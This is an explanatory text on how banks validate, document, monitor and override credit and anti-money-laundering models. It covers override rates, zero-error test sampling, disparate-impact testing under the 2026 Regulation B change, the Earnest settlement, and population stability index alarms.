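When a reviewer overrides the model, the bank can sometimes find out later whether the override was right. In override analysis, the bank records the reasons for overrides, tracks how often they happen, and compares the later outcomes with the model's forecast.

The OCC bulletin sorts the reasons for overrides into three types. A policy override follows a special rule that management has set for certain applications. An informational override is based on facts that the model doesn't have, such as the employer's letter. An intuitive override is based on what the bulletin calls "gut feeling". If a bank records the type of each override, it can check whether reviewers make better decisions when they have extra facts than when they rely on intuition.

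The bulletin also defines a high-side override rate, the share of applicants on the passing side of the cut-off whom the bank declines anyway, and a low-side rate, the share of those on the failing side whom it approves. If 1,200 of a day's 2,000 applicants pass and reviewers refuse 36 of them, the high-side rate is 3%. If reviewers approve 40 of the 800 who fail, the low-side rate is 5%. Some banks left everyone in the referral band out of these counts, which meant omitting most of the decisions that people made. The OCC considered this exclusion inappropriate and recommended using the top of the band as the cut-off. Approving an applicant with a score of 200 in a band from 190 to 210 would then count as a low-side override.

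The override rate alone doesn't show whether the overrides were good. Suppose reviewers approve 400 applicants in a year whose predicted default risk averages 12%, so the model predicts 48 defaults. The bank breaks even at 40. If only 28 default, the reviewers had useful information and the bank earns $36,000. If 48 default, the reviewers did no better than random selection and the bank loses $24,000. With 400 loans, chance alone can easily move the count by six or seven, so 40 defaults would be weak evidence either way.

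This check works only for loans the bank makes. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* describes the same problem in fraud detection, where a bank may discover that a purchase was fraudulent only if it lets the purchase through. To check its reviewers' refusals, a bank could lend to a few randomly chosen applicants whom the reviewers turned down but the model would have approved, and accept the extra defaults in exchange for what it learns.

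US supervisors used to discuss overrides in some detail. In 1997 the OCC was worried that "an excessive level of overrides negates the use of scoring models". It wanted banks to cap override rates and phase out overrides that they couldn't show to be effective. The 2011 guidance on model risk, known as SR 11-7, which the FDIC (the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation) adopted in 2017, treated overrides more as a sign of problems with the model. It says, "Banks should evaluate the reasons for overrides and track and analyze override performance." It adds that the model often needs revision if overrides are frequent or consistently improve results. Either view can be right, depending on how the overridden loans perform. If they do worse than forecast, the bank should restrict overrides. If loans to people with parental-leave letters keep doing better than forecast, it should add a question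 about leave to the application form so that reviewers have fewer such files to correct.

Overrides can also be unfair, because reviewers may make exceptions more readily for some groups than for others. The 1997 bulletin told examiners to look closely at this, for example by comparing applicants approved through an override with applicants from a legally protected group who were refused despite similar scores.

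The agencies withdrew both documents on 17 April 2026, as the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) records. The replacement, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, does not contain the word "override". It does keep the general practices that override analysis depends on: comparing a model's outputs with real outcomes, monitoring its performance, listening to its users, and adjusting or rebuilding it when it performs badly. *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a comparison of the old and new texts by the law firm Orrick, lists override analysis among the subjects no longer covered in detail. A bank that stops doing this analysis will find it hard to show that its reviewers improve on the model.

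### Money-laundering alerts

Banks also refer cases to analysts on a very large scale to look for money laundering. Software compares transactions with rules or a statistical model and raises an alert when it finds, for instance, a series of cash deposits just below a reporting limit. An analyst looks at what triggered the alert, the surrounding transactions and what the bank knows about the customer. According to *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026), the analyst then treats the activity as harmless, continues to monitor it or escalates it for investigation. An investigation may lead to a suspicious activity report to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury.

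A bank can decide which alerts analysts see first by running another model on the output of its rules. *Extracting Money Laundering Transactions from Quasi-Temporal Graph Representation* (2026) proposes one that scores each transaction partly by how unusual the sending and receiving accounts look within the network of payments. The model doesn't have to work in real time because, according to the paper, banks have up to 60 days to file a report. The paper also cautions that banks are more likely to be fined if they rely too heavily on automation, with no person validating alerts.

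A bank may automatically close the lowest-ranked alerts, often because they resemble alerts that an analyst has already cleared. This saves a lot of work, but if the analyst was wrong, the system can repeat the mistake indefinitely. In *What A $1.2 Billion Lesson Means For Your AI Strategy*, Crowley and Priamursky (2026) describe such a rule at Bank of America, whose system released payments when an alert matched criteria that an analyst had previously cleared as a false positive. They say it is unclear whether the bank used AI, but a closure rule learned by a model would carry the same risk and be harder to understand.

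The case for closing alerts automatically is that so many come to nothing. The Bank Policy Institute's *Getting to Effectiveness*, a 2018 study by a lobby group for large US banks, found that 19 banks reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed just over 640,000 suspicious activity reports. That is about 4 reports per 100 alerts, though the share of false alerts may not be exactly 96%, because one report can draw on several alerts and some reports start with a tip from staff. The reports themselves record only suspicions, and at the banks that kept track, a median of 4% led to follow-up inquiries from law enforcement.

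*Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) reports very different figures from one month's use of a new system for finding money mules, people whose accounts criminals use to move money. Three analysts found over 89% of its alerts useful, compared with 61% under the old rules. The number of alerts rose from 211 to 302 a month, so the number of useful ones rose from about 129 to 269. The trial was small, and the developers reported the results themselves. These alerts also can't have been much like the millions in the lobby group's study, since 61% were useful even under the old rules. A bank that quotes a false-positive rate needs to say which alerts it counted and how it decided that an alert was false.

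None of these figures measures how much money laundering the systems missed. To estimate that, a bank has to recheck cases that it closed or never opened. Suppose its software closes 10,000 alerts a month, and investigators re-examine 300 of them at random without knowing that the software had closed them. If six deserved a report, about 200 of the 10,000 probably did. Even if the investigators find none, the bank may have missed some. If 100 of the 10,000 deserved a report, a random sample of 300 would include none of them about 5% of the time.

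A bank can also sample activity just below the threshold for an alert, to see whether the threshold is too high. U.S. Bank did this, according to FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018). The bank had capped the number of alerts its software produced, and had only about 30 investigators even when its assets exceeded $340 billion. In November 2011, its staff concluded that, on average, 50% of the transactions sampled below the threshold over the past year had led to a suspicious activity report. Some employees wanted to lower the thresholds, but the bank stopped the testing in April 2012. A later review of limited periods led to 1,528 late reports on more than $318 million of suspicious activity that the bank had missed because it suppressed alerts. FinCEN's $185 million penalty also covered other failings.

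For small loans, a bank can reasonably let the number of reviewers influence the width of the band, because the alternative is an automatic decision that it has tested. Suspicious activity is different because US law requires banks to report it, and a bank can't meet that duty by reviewing only as many cases as its staff can handle. Bank of America's penalties of more than $1.21 billion in October 2026 show that this still matters after the withdrawal of the older guidance on models. According to Legal 500's *Record Penalty Against Bank Of America* (2026), the bank's validation reports had repeatedly identified reportable activity below its thresholds. Yet in 2021 the bank adjusted its system to reduce the caseload, lowering risk weights overall. When it finally lowered its thresholds, it expected to conduct twice as many investigations and need about 750 more staff.

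## Testing, independent validation and documentation before use

A bank that wants its loan system to decide alone has to find the system's faults before they affect customers. Suppose the bank in the loan example has built a new model to replace the one that scored the refused customer at 12%. The figures for the new model are also invented.

### From a stated purpose to a limited approval

The work starts with a written statement of purpose. The Federal Reserve and other federal banking agencies call this fundamental because it guides the choice of data and tests. "Predict credit risk" is too vague to test. A better statement would be "estimate the probability that an applicant for an unsecured loan of $500 to $5,000 will fall three payments behind within a year". From that statement, developers know which past loans to use, and validators know what would count as failure.

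The developers then check the data, here 60,000 loans made from 2022 to 2024. They look for missing incomes, duplicate customers and fields whose meaning changed during that period. One of the worst faults is a field that the bank fills in only after a loan goes bad. If the data include the number of calls from the collections department, for example, the model will predict defaults very well on old loans but badly on new ones, because applicants have not yet had any such calls about the loan they are applying for.

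Before building the model, the developers set aside a random fifth of the loans for an out-of-sample test, which shows how well the model predicts cases it has not learned from. An out-of-time test uses loans from a later period, in this case 2025. The share of correct predictions is a poor measure for either test. If 5% of borrowers default, a model that predicts that everyone will repay is right 95% of the time. A common alternative is to pair each defaulter with each borrower who repaid and count how often the model gave the defaulter the higher risk. Guessing scores 50% on this measure, and a perfect ranking scores 100%.

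The developers run the same tests on a simple scorecard that adds up points for eight facts about the applicant.

| Loans used for the test | New model | Simple scorecard |
|---|---|---|
| The loans it was built on | 82% | 75% |
| Held-out loans, 2022–2024 | 78% | 74% |
| Later loans, 2025 | 74% | 73% |

The new model's first drop in performance suggests that it had partly memorised the data it was built on, and the second suggests that some of the patterns it found did not last. Its lead over the scorecard shrinks from seven points to one. Without that comparison, 74% would have looked like a success. The bank might reasonably keep the scorecard, which is easier to explain to a refused customer.

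Stress tests show what happens if conditions change. In the loan example, an approved loan earns 300 − 3,000*d* dollars on average, where *d* is the default rate among approved borrowers. With 1,200 approvals a day and a default rate of 4%, the bank earns $216,000 a day. If a recession doubles the rate to 8%, the bank earns $72,000 a day, and at 10% it earns nothing. Validators can also enter a zero income or leave a field blank to see whether the system refers the case or returns a confident score.

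Validators also assess whether the model's design makes sense, which the agencies call conceptual soundness, because good test results don't establish this. They might ask why the model averages an applicant's income over only the last four months, since that understates the usual income of a steady earner on parental leave. If the model is a scorecard, they can read how many points it assigns to each fact about the applicant. For more complex models, the agencies suggest using measures of interpretability or comparing the model with others. A validator could raise one applicant's income in steps of $100, hold everything else fixed and plot the estimated risk. If the risk goes up as income rises from $4,000 to $4,500, the validator would ask the developers to explain why.

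The developers run many of these tests themselves and usually want the model to go live, so independent validators repeat the most important tests from the raw data and add their own. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies mention that development and validation teams have conflicting incentives, but they judge a validation by its rigour rather than by the bank's reporting lines. One practical sign of effective challenge is a list of models that the validators have changed or stopped.

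Approval should come with limits. The bank might approve the model for one year, for loans of up to $5,000 and for applicants with at least six months of account history, and have a person review all other applications. Using it for $20,000 car loans would need new analysis. The agencies accept that an urgent business need may lead a bank to use a model before validation is complete. In that case, they suggest telling the people affected about the model's limitations and adding controls, such as a cap on its use.

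Two validators working 35 hours a week for 12 weeks would spend 840 hours on this work. Reading every application takes about 333 hours a day, so validation would take as long as about two and a half days of full human review. Even if it took ten times as long, it would equal only 25 days of review. But the time saved is worthwhile only if validation finds the faults that matter.

### What an outsider must be able to reconstruct

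Documentation lets people who did not build the model, such as auditors, supervisors and the developers' successors, check the work. US supervisors now offer little detail on what it should contain. The Massachusetts Attorney General's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, a settlement with the student lender Earnest Operations, is more detailed. It requires Earnest to keep an inventory of its lending models that covers the training algorithms, the data used for training and testing, the parameters, the dates of use and the results of fair-lending tests. For each application, Earnest must keep the inputs, the model's prediction, how it used that prediction, the decision and any price offered. If the customer took the loan, it must also keep the repayment history.

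For the loan model, a useful file would allow an outsider to answer these questions:

| Document | What an outsider should be able to establish |
|---|---|
| Statement of purpose | Whether a particular use was within what the bank intended |
| Data record | Which loans the developers used, which they dropped and why |
| Development record | How to rebuild the model, and which alternatives the developers rejected |
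| Test report | How to rerun every test, including those the model failed |
| Validation report | What the validators objected to, who replied and what changed |
| Approval | Who accepted the remaining risk, with what limits and until when |
| Decision log | Which inputs, model version and cut-off produced one customer's result |

The bank can test the file by asking a competent person who didn't work on the model to use it to reproduce the refused customer's 12% score. If she gets 14%, something is missing from the file, perhaps the software version or the rule for filling in a blank income field. Storing the file costs little, but writing it takes expensive developer time, and developers are likely to resent spending that time on models they later abandon. A complete file lets other people find a model's faults but doesn't correct them.

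### What 300 clean cases prove

Suppose the validators check 300 applications against payslips and find that the system read every income correctly. It would be tempting to report an error rate of zero. But if the true error rate were 1%, the probability of 300 correct readings in a row would be

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 4.9%

A clean result would be even less likely at any higher error rate. The bank can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%, but not that it is much lower. On 500,000 applications a year, a rate just under 1% would still mean almost 5,000 misread incomes.

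As a rule of thumb, *n* test cases with no errors support a claim that the error rate is below 3/*n*. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, the bank needs about 3,000 error-free cases. At ten minutes each, the checking time rises from 50 hours to 500. If the test plan allows one error, the bank needs 473 cases, rather than 299, to support the 1% claim.

This calculation assumes that the bank picks the cases at random and that errors are independent. Suppose the 300 applicants work for only 30 employers, ten at each, and the system either always reads an employer's payslips correctly or always misreads them. The validators have then in effect tested only 30 cases, and a clean result shows only that the system misreads the payslips of fewer than about 9.5% of employers. If next year's applicants are a different kind of customer, a test on last year's gives no such assurance about them.

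The zero-error test works for facts that someone can look up, such as an income or the reason printed on a refusal notice, but not for risk scores, which the bank can check only against default rates across many loans.

### Testing for discrimination

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) forbids lenders from discriminating on grounds such as race, sex, religion, national origin, marital status and age. Lawyers distinguish disparate treatment, in which a lender treats someone differently because of such a characteristic, from disparate impact, in which a neutral policy falls more heavily on one group and the lender has no adequate justification. A model with no field for race can still have a disparate impact because other fields, such as address or university, may be closely related to race.

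The usual first check compares approval rates by group. Suppose that, of 2,000 applicants, 1,500 belong to group A and 500 to group B, and that the model approves 960 from group A and 240 from group B. The approval rates are 64% and 48%. The adverse impact ratio is the lower rate divided by the higher one:

48% ÷ 64% = 0.75

In 1978, US employment regulators adopted a rule of thumb that treats a ratio below 0.80 as a warning sign, and lenders have borrowed it. A ratio of 0.75 doesn't show why the gap exists. Group B may have lower incomes on average, or the model may overstate that group's risk. A model with a ratio of 0.85 may still have problems.

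With this many applicants, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about five percentage points, so the 16-point gap is almost certainly real. If the test had included only 20 applicants from group B, chance could easily have produced a gap that large.

The bank also has to know which group each applicant belongs to. US rules generally stop lenders from asking about race on an ordinary consumer loan except as part of a self-test, so banks often estimate it from surnames and addresses. Mistakes in these estimates tend to hide differences between groups. If 150 of the 500 people labelled as group B really belong to group A, and 150 group B applicants are labelled as group A, the measured approval rates become 62.4% for group A and 52.8% for group B. The ratio rises to 0.85 and the warning disappears, although the model's decisions have not changed.

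If the ratio is low, the next step is to look for a less discriminatory alternative, a version of the model that performs about as well with a smaller gap. Developers can remove or change one field at a time and retrain the model, or use software to generate hundreds of versions. In the example below, every version approves 1,200 applicants.

| Version | Group A approved | Group B approved | Ratio | Default rate | Daily profit |
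|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All fields | 960 (64.0%) | 240 (48.0%) | 0.75 | 4.0% | $216,000 |
| Without years at current address | 942 (62.8%) | 258 (51.6%) | 0.82 | 4.1% | $212,400 |
| Also without the credit bureau record | 923 (61.5%) | 277 (55.4%) | 0.90 | 5.0% | $180,000 |

Without the years at the current address, the bank loses less than 2% of its profit and approves 18 more people from group B each day and 18 fewer from group A, because the total stays the same. If it also removes the credit bureau record, it loses about 17% of its profit, and more of the people it approves default, which harms them too. Most people would probably consider the second version a real alternative and have doubts about the third. No formula sets the acceptable loss of profit, so the bank should record who decided and why.

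Removing a field doesn't always help, because the model may recover the same information from other fields. Removing it can also reduce accuracy, as happened with the "fair" model in the JRC experiment. Developers therefore have to measure the effect of each change.

### Federal policy on disparate impact in late 2026

The federal legal reason for running these tests has weakened. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes Regulation B, which implements ECOA. Since 1977, the regulation had referred to an "effects test", another name for disparate impact. CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule published on 22 April and effective from 21 July, removed the test and added a statement that ECOA does not provide for it. The law firm Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) says this is the first time in nearly 50 years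 that the regulator has taken this position.

The CFPB argues that ECOA lacks the effects-based wording that the Supreme Court has relied on in other statutes, and that the old regulation rested on congressional reports rather than the statute's text. According to Mondaq's *Advocacy Groups And Private Companies File Lawsuit Against Revised ECOA Rule* (2026), opponents reply that ECOA's phrase "on the basis of" is not limited to intentional discrimination. The Supreme Court has never decided whether ECOA also covers unintentional discrimination.

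The CFPB also closed all open examinations and investigations that relied on disparate impact, according to Legal 500's *CFPB Releases Annual Fair Lending Report For 2025* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission, which also enforces consumer law, announced on 7 August that it would no longer pursue disparate-impact claims. According to *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), a review by GAO, Congress's audit office, the CFPB concedes that some consumers may face greater barriers to credit but says it lacks the data to quantify the rule's effects on lenders' costs and legal exposure.

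Two lawsuits could reverse the change. Advocacy groups and two companies that sell statistical analysis or bias-testing services to lenders filed the first in Washington, D.C., in May. The rule remains in force, and these plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend it. *CFPB Says Anti-Bias Rule Rollback Tracks Fair Lending Law* (Perera, 2026) reported in November that the CFPB had urged the judge to uphold the rule. The last brief is due on 12 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *Lawsuit Challenging CFPB's Revised ECOA Rule Moves Forward* (2026), so a decision before then is unlikely. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association filed the second suit on 29 October, according to the plaintiffs' lawyers' announcement, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026).

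The rollback matters most for loans like the one in the example. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate-impact claims, so mortgage lenders still faced these claims after the CFPB issued its rule. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) predicts that the rule will have the largest effects on credit that act doesn't cover, such as credit cards, personal loans and some car loans.

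State law may still apply to these loans. In joint guidance, attorneys general from 14 states said that disparate-impact protections remain enforceable and recommended scrutiny of algorithms, according to Legal 500's *Consumer Finance Regulatory And Litigation News And Trends* (2026). New York's financial regulator reminded lenders in April that a disparate impact may be unlawful under state law. Mondaq's *Mortgage Banking Update* (2026) notes that Illinois has enacted its own disparate-impact standard for credit decisions. A bank that lends in several states would therefore take a considerable risk if it stopped testing.

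The new federal rule may also complicate the search for alternatives. It still treats a neutral criterion as discriminatory if the lender uses it as a proxy with the intention of "advantaging or disadvantaging" people because of a protected characteristic. Someone could argue that a bank that drops a field specifically to approve more people from group B has that intention. The bank would probably have a stronger position if it could show that the field added little to the prediction, which is another reason to keep the comparison table. How courts will treat such a choice is uncertain.

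### The Earnest settlement

Massachusetts had already pursued a lender over missing tests. On 10 July 2025, its attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student loan lender (Massachusetts Attorney General, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). Earnest denied the allegations and admitted no violation, and no court has ruled on them because the case settled.

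The Massachusetts Attorney General alleged that Earnest never tested its models for disparate impact or checked the effect of individual inputs. One input in its refinancing model was the Cohort Default Rate, the average rate at which a university's former students default on their loans. The Attorney General alleged that using this input made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely than white applicants to lose points. Earnest removed it in September 2017. Comparing approval rates with and without the input, as in the table above, is the obvious way to detect such an effect.

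Earnest's policy also required staff to certify to the compliance officer that any new lending criterion complied with fair-lending rules. According to the attorney general, the compliance officer never received a written certification.

The allegations about underwriters are just as serious. Written policy required a senior credit officer or committee to approve any exception to the model's recommendation, but until 2018 underwriters could in practice override both decisions and prices. Earnest had no written policy for making exceptions and no practice for recording them. Underwriters had a five-page list of factors to consider but no instructions for weighing them. They could give better terms to someone who worked at a top law firm, even when the model's score indicated a higher rate. Some applicants with similar finances received different results.

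Refusal notices could also give customers the wrong explanation, even though employees worked with the software to prepare them. Employees had to choose reasons from a menu that did not contain all the real ones, so they sometimes chose an incorrect reason. When a later model failed to generate a specific reason, an employee had to work out why the lending model had refused the applicant, but could not see how it had reached that result.

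The settlement therefore doesn't clearly favour either human review or documented testing. The CFPB's new commentary on Regulation B notes that scoring systems generally treat applicants objectively, and that disparate treatment could arise when a lender combines them with individual discretion. The allegations about Earnest's underwriters fit that concern. But the Cohort Default Rate applied to everyone in the same way, and that did not prevent its alleged effect. Earnest must now test its models every year, and if it uses human judgement in lending, it must train the underwriters, monitor their decisions annually and document them.

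The settlement also requires Earnest to list and test simple rules. Until June 2023, Earnest automatically refused applicants who were neither citizens nor green card holders, before it assessed their ability to repay. The federal agencies' definition of a model excludes simple deterministic rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. A bank that tested only what fits that definition could miss a rule that refuses more people than its model does.

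### Refused applicants have no repayment record

If the bank has refused almost all applicants with scores above 10%, it has almost no data on loans to people who score 12%, so tests on past loans can't show whether the model overstates their risk. The few applicants whom reviewers approved as exceptions are poor evidence about the rest, because reviewers chose them for having something in their favour, such as an employer's letter.

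The cheapest remedy is reject inference, which fills in the missing outcomes with assumptions. Developers might assume that refused applicants would have defaulted 1.3 times as often as the model predicts, then try 1.0 and 1.6 to see whether the conclusions change. This shows how much the conclusions depend on the missing outcomes, but not what those outcomes would have been. The bank can also buy credit bureau records on how refused applicants repaid other lenders. These cover only people who got a loan elsewhere, possibly on different terms.

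Collecting real evidence is more expensive. Suppose the bank approves a random 1,000 applicants it would otherwise reject, whose predicted default rates average 15%. If the predictions are right, the bank loses about $150,000 and learns the default rate to within about two percentage points either way. If only 9% default, it earns $30,000 and learns that it has been turning away good customers. The experiment would also harm some borrowers, since about 150 of them would default if the predictions are right.

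Developers can avoid the problem of missing repayment records by training a model to copy past decisions, since every applicant received one. The Massachusetts Attorney General alleged that Earnest designed a later model partly or wholly to replicate decisions from its refinancing business, and that those decisions were arbitrary and unfair. Such a model can pass every test of agreement with past decisions while repeating their mistakes.

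### Rare groups are thinly sampled

Even among borrowers with a repayment record, some groups are too small to test. Suppose that 50 of the 10,000 loans in the test data went to people recently on parental leave, and that the model gives them an average default risk of 5%. The bank should see two or three defaults if the model is right, and about five if the true rate is 10%. If the bank treated five or more defaults as a sign of a problem, it would flag a correct estimate about 10% of the time and miss a doubled default rate about 43% of the time.

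About 150 loans would be enough for a reasonably reliable test. The bank could make the collection period three times as long to get them, but the oldest loans might no longer be representative. It could also pool data with other lenders, which Regulation B allows for building a scoring system, but it would have to validate the system on its own data once it has them. Until then, the bank can send applications from members of the group to a reviewer, provided the reviewer has information the model lacks.

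### Vendors withhold code and data

Many banks buy models instead of building them, and a vendor may treat the code, training data and method as trade secrets. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies still expect a bank to understand the design, development data and performance of any model it buys. The bank can negotiate access for its validators or an outside expert under a confidentiality agreement, though a small bank may have little bargaining power.

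Otherwise, the bank can test the model from the outside. It can submit old applications, compare the scores with later repayments and change one input at a time. This can reveal that the model penalises a particular postcode, but the bank can't test every combination of inputs. Six inputs with ten possible values each produce a million combinations, and the vendor may charge for every score. Outside testing also can't reliably show whether the vendor trained the model on some of the bank's test loans, which would make the model look more accurate than it is. If the bank still has serious doubts, it can restrict the model to small loans or choose a simpler model that it can inspect.

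### A good average can hide individual wrongs

Suppose the model predicts 500 defaults among 10,000 borrowers and exactly 500 occur. The overall result is perfect, but it could come from two errors that cancel out:

| Borrowers | Number | Predicted defaults | Actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income fell in the past year | 1,000 | 80 | 40 |
| Everyone else | 9,000 | 420 | 460 |
| Total | 10,000 | 500 | 500 |

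The model scores people whose income recently fell as twice as risky as they are. If the same error affects applicants, a woman with a true risk of 6% is scored at 12% and refused. She then has no repayment record, so she doesn't appear in the table.

Validators can look for such errors by breaking the results into smaller groups. But if they test 100 groups at the usual 5% significance level, about five will look faulty by chance, and someone has to investigate each one. Validators can also read the files on which the new model and the simple scorecard disagree most, which may reveal a problem nobody thought to test for.

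Neither method can find every individual error, because a default rate can be measured only across a group of applicants. Once the bank knows that the model makes errors on applicants whose income has recently fallen, it can correct the model or send their applications to a human reviewer. If these applicants make up 10% of the 2,000 daily applications, the bank needs about five reviewers to read their files.

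## Monitoring after launch

A model that passed all its tests in March can go wrong in June because the economy weakens, the bank advertises to a new kind of customer, or a programmer alters a field the model relies on. Ongoing monitoring is meant to catch such changes. It examines decisions the bank has already made, so the longer a fault takes to find, the more customers receive wrong decisions.

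### What the bank measures

The Federal Reserve and its sister agencies prescribe no list of measures. They write that the scope and frequency of monitoring depend on the type of model, its materiality and the data available. For the loan model, a bank might track these:

| Measure | Example | When a change becomes visible |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Share of applications with no recorded income | Same day |
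| Scores | Share of applicants in each score band | Same day to a week |
| Decisions | Approval rate | Same day |
| Complaints | Refused customers who say the bank has their income wrong | Days to weeks |
| Group differences | Ratio of two groups' approval rates | About a month |
| Outcomes | Actual defaults compared with predicted ones | Three months to more than a year |

The fast measures show that something has changed, but not whether the model is wrong. If the approval rate drops from 60% to 50%, the model may be faulty, or new advertising may have attracted riskier applicants whom it is right to refuse. The model can also be wrong when the fast measures haven't changed. At the start of a recession, application forms can look the same as before even though more of the applicants are about to lose their jobs. The scores then look normal too, and the model understates the risk until the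 defaults arrive.

Group differences take longer to measure because one group may be small. Suppose the bank launched the version of the model with an adverse impact ratio of 0.82. With 500 applicants a day from the smaller group, the daily ratio commonly varies by about 0.04 in either direction by chance. The monthly ratio varies by only about 0.01, so a monthly figure of 0.78 would be a real deterioration.

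### Alarm levels and who answers them

In draft guidance released for consultation in June 2026, the FSB generally prefers that firms set performance thresholds before they see the results. The thresholds should separate acceptable results from those that need investigation and those that point to a serious problem. Otherwise, a manager whose sales targets depend on the model can explain away almost any bad result.

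An alarm set close to the normal approval rate catches faults sooner but goes off by mistake more often. If a bank receives 2,000 applications a day and normally approves 60%, chance moves the rate by about one percentage point from day to day. An alarm set at 2.2 points either side of normal goes off by mistake about once a month, and one set at 3.3 points does so about once in 18 months. If a fault lowers the approval rate by two points, the first alarm catches it after two or three days on average and the second after about eight.

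The more measures a bank tracks, the more false alarms it gets. With 100 independent measures, the narrow limits produce four or five false alarms a day, and staff will soon stop looking at them. Even the wide limits produce one about every four days. These figures assume that the mix of applicants is the same every day, which is doubtful around paydays and holidays, so a bank should base its limits on its own past variation.

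Each alarm needs a named person who must respond by a deadline. Someone also needs the authority to restrict the model without first asking the department that profits from it. Otherwise the bank may end the testing that raised the alarm, as U.S. Bank did with its money-laundering thresholds. For an AI agent that can move money, even a prompt human response may be too late, so the agent may need an automatic stop.

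### The population stability index

Banks commonly watch for changes in their applicants with the population stability index. It compares the share of applicants in each score band now (*a*) with the share when the bank built the model (*b*):

index = sum over all bands of (*a* − *b*) · ln(*a*/*b*)

Suppose the bank originally divided applicants into five equal bands, from safest to riskiest, and the shares have since moved.

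| Band | Original share | Current share | Contribution to the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (safest) | 20% | 10% | 0.069 |
| 2 | 20% | 15% | 0.014 |
| 3 | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| 4 | 20% | 25% | 0.011 |
| 5 (riskiest) | 20% | 30% | 0.041 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.135 |

By convention, a bank takes no action when the index is below 0.10, investigates when it is between 0.10 and 0.25, and may have to rebuild the model when it is above 0.25. The bank in the example should therefore investigate.

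The index doesn't show which way applicants have moved. If the shares had shifted toward the safe end instead, to 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10%, the index would still be 0.135. If the bank approves everyone in the first three bands, the shift toward the risky end reduces approvals from 1,200 to 900 a day, while the shift toward the safe end raises them to 1,500. The index also contains no information about defaults, so it can't show whether the scores are still accurate.

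The alarm levels have a weak statistical basis. Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues (2023), in *The Population Resemblance Statistic*, trace them to a 1994 book by Lewis, who did not derive them from sample size or any defined amount of change. Yurdakul (2018), in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*, notes that banks use them without considering how often they raise false alarms or miss real shifts.

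Sample size strongly affects the index. When Potgieter and colleagues simulated unchanged portfolios of 50 borrowers in ten bands, the index still reached 0.25, the level that suggests rebuilding the model, about 24% of the time. When they simulated a real shift with a true index of 0.10, the index reached 0.25 in 55% of cases with 50 borrowers but in only 0.03% with 500. The same shift could therefore lead a small lender to rebuild its model when a large lender would not.

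The false alarms in small portfolios are a defect. The result for 500 borrowers is less serious, because a larger sample should give a figure close to the true 0.10, and on the customary scale that level warrants an investigation rather than a new model. The main weakness is that nobody has shown that a shift of 0.09 is harmless for a particular bank.

An ordinary significance test wouldn't solve this. With 40,000 applications a month, it would flag a shift of half a percentage point from one band to another, which hardly matters. Potgieter and colleagues propose that the bank decide how large a shift in any band it can tolerate, then calculate an alarm level that fits its sample size and number of bands. Their measure adds up (*a* − *b*)²/*b*, which gives 0.125 in the example, so the improvement comes mainly from the alarm level, not the formula.

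A manager can reason about such a tolerance. If the five bands have average default risks of 2, 4, 6, 13 and 25%, and no band's share of applicants shifts by more than five percentage points, the average risk of all applicants can change by no more than 2.5 points. Someone still has to decide whether a 2.5-point change is acceptable, but bankers are better placed to answer that lending question than a question about logarithms.

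### What follows an alarm

The bank first has to find out whether a shift in scores comes from the applicants, the data, the software or the model. A quick check is to run yesterday's applications through last month's version of the software. If the scores differ, a software change is probably the cause. If they don't, the applicants or the data they supply have probably changed.

If the model still ranks borrowers correctly but understates their risk, the bank can recalibrate it by re-estimating the probability of default for each score. Until then it can apply an overlay, a temporary correction to the output, such as adding four percentage points to every score. If the ranking itself has deteriorated, the bank has to redevelop the model. The FSB also mentions limiting a system to lower-risk uses or increasing human oversight until concerns ease, and regards many such measures as temporary.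 The loan bank could lower its limit from $5,000 to $1,000, or send every application with a recent fall in income to a reviewer.

If the fault is serious, the bank may have to switch the model off and use something else in its place. A bank that kept only three reviewers for referrals can't go back to human decisions, which would take 48 reviewers. The simple scorecard that ranked borrowers almost as well as the new model would make a good fallback, provided the bank has kept it running in the background and knows it still works.

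### How many customers a fault reaches first

Suppose a fault gives 0.5% of applicants the wrong decision, or 10 customers a day, and is too subtle to move any of the daily measures. The bank re-examines a random 1% of its decisions after the event, which is 20 files a day. In 30 days it reads 600 files. The chance that none of them contains the fault is

0.995⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 4.9%

The bank therefore needs about 30 days for a 95% chance of seeing even one faulty case, and by then the fault has affected about 300 customers. It may be luckier, since it has an even chance of seeing one within seven days. A larger sample speeds things up:

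| Share of decisions re-examined | Reviewers needed | Days for a 95% chance of seeing one faulty case | Customers affected by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5 | 30 | 300 |
| 5% | 2.4 | 6 | 60 |
| 10% | 4.8 | 3 | 30 |

The last column is roughly 3 divided by the share of decisions re-examined, however common the fault is. If the fault affected only 0.1% of decisions, or two customers a day, the bank would need 150 days to find it, and about 300 customers would again have suffered. A bank that chooses a 1% sample in effect accepts that a hidden fault may reach some 300 people before anyone sees an example.

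A reviewer may also see an example without recognising the fault, and may well correct the first misread income and move on. If the model's ordinary error rate is 2%, those 600 files contain about 12 ordinary errors and three that come from the fault. If the bank investigates only after three similar cases, it needs about 63 days for a 95% chance of reaching that point, and by then the fault will have affected about 630 customers.

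Complaints can act as a second sample. If 5% of the customers affected by a fault complain and give the right reason, the bank has a 95% chance of receiving at least one such complaint within six days, by which time the fault has affected 60 people. This check costs little, but it works only if someone sorts complaints by cause. Complaints are also a biased sample. People who find it hard to write to a bank are less likely to complain, so a fault that mainly affects them will go unnoticed for longer.

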